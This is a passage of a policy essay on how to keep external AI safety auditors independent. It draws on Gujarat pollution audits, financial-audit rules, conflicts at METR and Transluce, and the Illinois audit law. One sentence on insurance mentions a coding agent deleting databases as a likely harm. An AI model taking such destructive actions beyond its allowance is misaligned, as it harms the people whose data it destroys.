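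Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Higher pay alone seems unlikely to have been enough, because honest work cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more per plant and average pay rose by only 21,000. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on each other. An auditor who expects backchecks still gains from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose their auditors, and a plant can pay its auditor on the side if nobody checks the readings.

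About 30% of the plants filed no audit in the first year, though the two groups filed at similar rates. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

A second team can recheck many of the findings behind a rating of catastrophic risk, such as the results of a capability test or an attack on a filter, but nobody can check the rating itself the way a second laboratory can remeasure waste water. Suppose a review contains 50 such findings and five are wrong. If a second team rechecks ten chosen at random, it has about a 69% chance of testing at least one of the five. These checks would not catch misjudgements about how the findings fit together.

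### Protections from financial auditing

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, usually through a committee of the board, and lawmakers have added rules to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. Many of the U.S. rules date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed.

| Protection | Example of a rule | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
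| No equity | Members of a US audit team can't own shares in the client | Reviewers sell their shares in the developer first |
| Limit on income from one client | 10% of the firm's fees for a listed company in Britain; 15% in the international accountants' code | A reviewer needs many clients |
| No consulting | US law bans auditors from keeping a client's books, among other services | A firm that designs a filter can't review it |
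| Cooling-off period | A US firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on its audit in the past year | A reviewer can't move straight into a senior job at the developer |
| Rotation | The lead partner changes after five years in the US; the whole firm changes after ten in the EU, with possible extensions | New people look at the developer's methods |
| Public register of interests | British members of parliament have 28 days to register a new interest | Anyone can look up a reviewer's shares, jobs and donors |
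| Oversight body | A US board registers, inspects and fines audit firms | Someone checks the checkers |

A British firm normally has to give up a listed client that regularly provides more than 10% of its fees. Under the international code, getting more than 15% of fees from one client two years in a row leads to disclosure and an extra outside review, and the firm normally has to resign after five years.

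Either limit would be hard to apply to AI. If a firm reviewed only frontier developers and each paid the same, it would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% one. METR found only twelve developers with published safety frameworks in December 2025, so a specialist firm would have to work for most of them. A large accounting firm could easily meet either limit, since AI would provide a small share of its income, but it would have to hire most of the AI expertise it needed.

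A limit on fees would also not cover donations. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received no money from AI developers themselves in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Outsiders can discuss these donations only because Transluce publishes the figures. The gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that gives a donor editorial control. Still, donors whose wealth is largely in Anthropic shares have less to give when the shares fall, so a damaging finding about Anthropic could shrink Transluce's budget even if no donor objected.

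The ban on consulting addresses the risk that auditors will review their own work, as well as the financial conflict. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it disputed Enron's accounts. AI evaluators face similar temptations as they start selling products. For example, Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so it couldn't impartially review the monitoring of a developer that used it. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. If a consulting firm also earns money by installing Claude for its own clients, it has a reason to want Claude to look safe.

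The case for rotating reviewers is weaker than its popularity suggests. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant when 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant, because each new auditor also had to please the plant. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for compulsory rotation in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it for audit firms. In AI, rotating whole organisations would lose much of what a team learns about a developer's systems. Rotating individuals within the organisation would keep some of that knowledge and still break up long friendships.

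The experiments with jars of coins suggest that disclosure alone can make advisers' advice worse. A register of interests would be more useful to an official who assigns reviewers than to a reader of the finished report, because the official can choose a different reviewer.

An oversight body for auditors could apply the lesson of the backchecks. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for the reviewer who asks for the least.

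### Too few experts for strict rules

Strict rules could leave almost nobody to do the reviews, because so many of the qualified people work for developers or used to.

Suppose 60 people can competently judge a developer's safeguards against biological misuse. Thirty work for developers, and 18 of the other 30 left one within the past two years. A rule that bars everyone with recent industry experience leaves 12 reviewers. If the rule instead bars people only from reviewing their own former employer, and the 18 came in roughly equal numbers from five companies, each company has about 26 reviewers to choose from. The narrower rule keeps most of the expertise, but it would let a former OpenAI employee who still holds OpenAI shares review a competitor, so it should also require reviewers to sell any shares they hold in frontier developers.

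Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could share an audit, through subcontracts or a consortium. A firm with strong financial independence could lead the audit and sign the conclusion, while specialists with closer ties to the industry run particular tests. This keeps people with conflicts of interest from deciding the conclusion, although the lead auditor may not be able to tell when a specialist's test is too lenient. They also propose several grades of accreditation, which would let newcomers start on simpler work.

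Transluce uses a third approach. Staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce either recuses them or gives their work extra scrutiny. It always recuses anyone who works for the developer under evaluation or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. This lets staff with mild conflicts contribute their expertise, but Transluce itself decides which conflicts are mild.

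The shortage of experts is a good reason to phase in some of the rules but a poor reason to drop the ban on equity, since experts can sell their shares without losing their expertise. High pay at AI companies causes part of the shortage, and evaluators with larger and more secure budgets could hire some of the experts who work there.

### Conflict disclosures under AEF-1

Transluce wrote its conflict of interest policy to meet requirement 2.3 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Under that requirement, evaluators must publish such a policy and follow it.

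Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators have to disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. The standard is also lenient about family, friends and colleagues, doesn't address the hope of future access, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

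Bak-Coleman combines several of these gaps in one imaginary case. A man gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the developer, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up.

The whole case is far-fetched, but each part of it is ordinary. Transluce's automatic recusal wouldn't apply to the sister's shares, because it covers spouses and dependants but not siblings. The brother would have to report the potential conflict, and his colleagues would decide whether it mattered. A pending job offer is easier to regulate. An evaluator could require staff to report any job approach from a developer within a day, and take them off work on that developer until they have refused and some months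 have passed.

The donor gap is harder to close because a large charity may hold thousands of investments and change them weekly. A workable rule could be limited to an evaluator's largest donors and their stakes in frontier developers.

### METR as a hard case

METR has refused more kinds of funding than most evaluators have. It says it is funded by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations that frontier companies' employees make or direct. Its rule on employee donations seems to have been looser in the past. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune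 from conflicting incentives".

METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it relies on for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Its published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in every frontier company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", citing METR's friendships, funding, size and authority.

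Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic couldn't pass the accountants' test. The objection is serious, and readers can't tell from METR's general statement whether the people who wrote a particular review have such ties. It would help if METR disclosed these ties in each review, as it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job at Anthropic.

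Gyges argues that METR's free use of the companies' models, which are their main product, could be worth millions of dollars. It doesn't enrich anyone at METR, but if a developer withdrew it, METR would have to raise the money or do less research. Donors could remove this dependence by paying the ordinary price for METR's use of models.

The argument about donors is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient funded the research centre that METR grew out of. METR has since received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR but admits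 having no proof. The grants don't show that anyone influenced a review, but they do show a limit of METR's donation rule, which covers companies' employees but, as METR summarises it, not their investors.

METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges doubts that METR could even record what the company does. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, which is more than Gyges implies, but they also do research and work with other companies. Six people inside Anthropic can investigate a few questions well but can't watch everything.

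Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, so the comparison with bank supervisors fails. But a reviewer with no power to punish can still produce useful evidence, as long as nobody mistakes the review for regulation.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI as a grave danger. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might make a reviewer too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is very dangerous might make the same reviewer too harsh. These biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because a reviewer could be harsh about AI in general and still trust one company more than its rivals.

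METR's published work doesn't settle the dispute, since an independent reviewer and a friendly one might both have accepted Anthropic's low risk ratings while criticising its evidence. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts and publish the result. This would cost little compared with METR's budget and would replace much of the guesswork. Until then, METR seems independent enough to be a valuable source of evidence about Anthropic, but not to be its only outside check.

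### What current rules require

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The code exempts a model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. It also exempts a company that looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint any. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because companies run the search and choose the evaluator themselves, a company that doesn't want outside testing has a reason to advertise unattractive terms.

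Illinois has gone further, becoming the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In May 2026 the state senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5, and the house approved it by 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records. The governor signed it in July. The yearly audits start in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

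The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays can't depend on the results. The auditor's report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any that its staff have.

A few invented cases show how far the test reaches:

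- An audit firm owns one share in the developer. Read literally, the act bars the firm, because it sets no minimum size for an interest.
- The firm gets 80% of its income from the developer. The act has no income limit, so the firm probably qualifies, unless a court counts that much dependence as a financial interest.
- The lead auditor left the developer last month. The act has no cooling-off period, so the report only has to list the conflict.
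- The firm designed the controls that it is now auditing. The act doesn't mention consulting or self-review.
- The developer replaces a strict auditor with a lenient one after a year. The act allows this and doesn't ask for an explanation.

The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, those standards include their own rules on independence, so a court might read some of those rules into the act. Nobody has settled how the standards apply to AI.

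The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the act and the company's internal controls, so it is closer to a compliance review than an adequacy review.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but state officials have no explicit right to that copy, as DLA Piper (2026) points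 out. An official who suspects that a redaction hides something important may therefore need to go to court to see the full report.

Companies have made voluntary promises at the federal level. According to Anthropic, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 includes a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

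One complaint about the accord is that it doesn't define independence. A company could meet the pledge by hiring an auditor that also sells it consulting, earns most of its income from the company, or employs people who recently worked for the company. The early deadline makes this more likely, because a company with less than a month to find an auditor will tend to hire one it already knows.

The SAFE AI Act would rely less on companies' choices by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is still a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

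### Other ways to choose and pay reviewers

Each of these arrangements takes at least one decision away from the developer:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers or donors, through the fund | A large contributor can threaten to leave |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer, at a fixed rate | The regulator has to know who is competent |
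| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Verifiers can compete by being lenient |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's loss stops at the policy limit |
| Public inspectors | The government | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Low salaries and political pressure |

A *pooled fund* pays reviewers from shared money, so no single payment is tied to a particular report. The fund needn't be large: at Brundage and colleagues' rough price of $1 million or more for a moderate-assurance audit, auditing a dozen developers would cost $12 million or more a year. A compulsory levy would work better than voluntary contributions, because a developer that disliked a report couldn't stop paying. The fund's managers would need their own conflict rules, since companies would have good reason to seek seats on its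 board.

*Assignment by a regulator* removes the developer's choice, and it has more direct support from the Gujarat experiment than the other options here. Random assignment was easy there because dozens of certified firms could do the work. In AI, the regulator might have only two or three qualified candidates after excluding those with conflicts. Even then, the developer couldn't pick the most lenient reviewer or dismiss a strict one. The developer should be able to object for a stated reason, such as a reviewer's recent work for a competitor, as long as the regulator makes the decision.

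Under a system of *licensed private verifiers*, the government approves organisations and developers choose among them. Competition could produce better methods, and the government wouldn't need to employ every specialist. But Gujarat's old system was similar. The regulator could withdraw auditors' certificates for false reports, yet auditors reported nearly a third of readings as compliant when they weren't. Licensing needs someone to repeat the verifiers' work and revoke licences when the results don't match.

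*Compulsory insurance* gives a private company a reason to estimate the risk correctly, because an insurer that underestimates it loses money. The incentive is too weak for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. If a $20 million inspection would halve that chance, the insurer wouldn't pay for it, because it would save only $5 million a year in expected claims, even though total expected damage would fall by $500 million a year. Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Insurance is therefore much better suited to harms such as a coding agent deleting databases than to harms from biological weapons.

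*Public inspectors* can have legal powers that METR lacks, such as entering a company uninvited and demanding records. They don't depend on the developer for contracts, but they may hope to work for it later, and a government that wants AI investment may prefer mild reports. The 737 MAX investigations showed that legal authority is of little use to an agency that lacks accurate information about what it regulates. Inspectors would need a cooling-off period, pay high enough to attract specialists, and a right to publish that a minister can't overrule.

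A state could combine some of these arrangements by collecting a levy, assigning reviewers from a vetted list and having a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. This would come close to the Gujarat system, and Illinois could do much of it before its first audits in 2028. The same organisations could carry out most of the work, but the developer would no longer choose among them.
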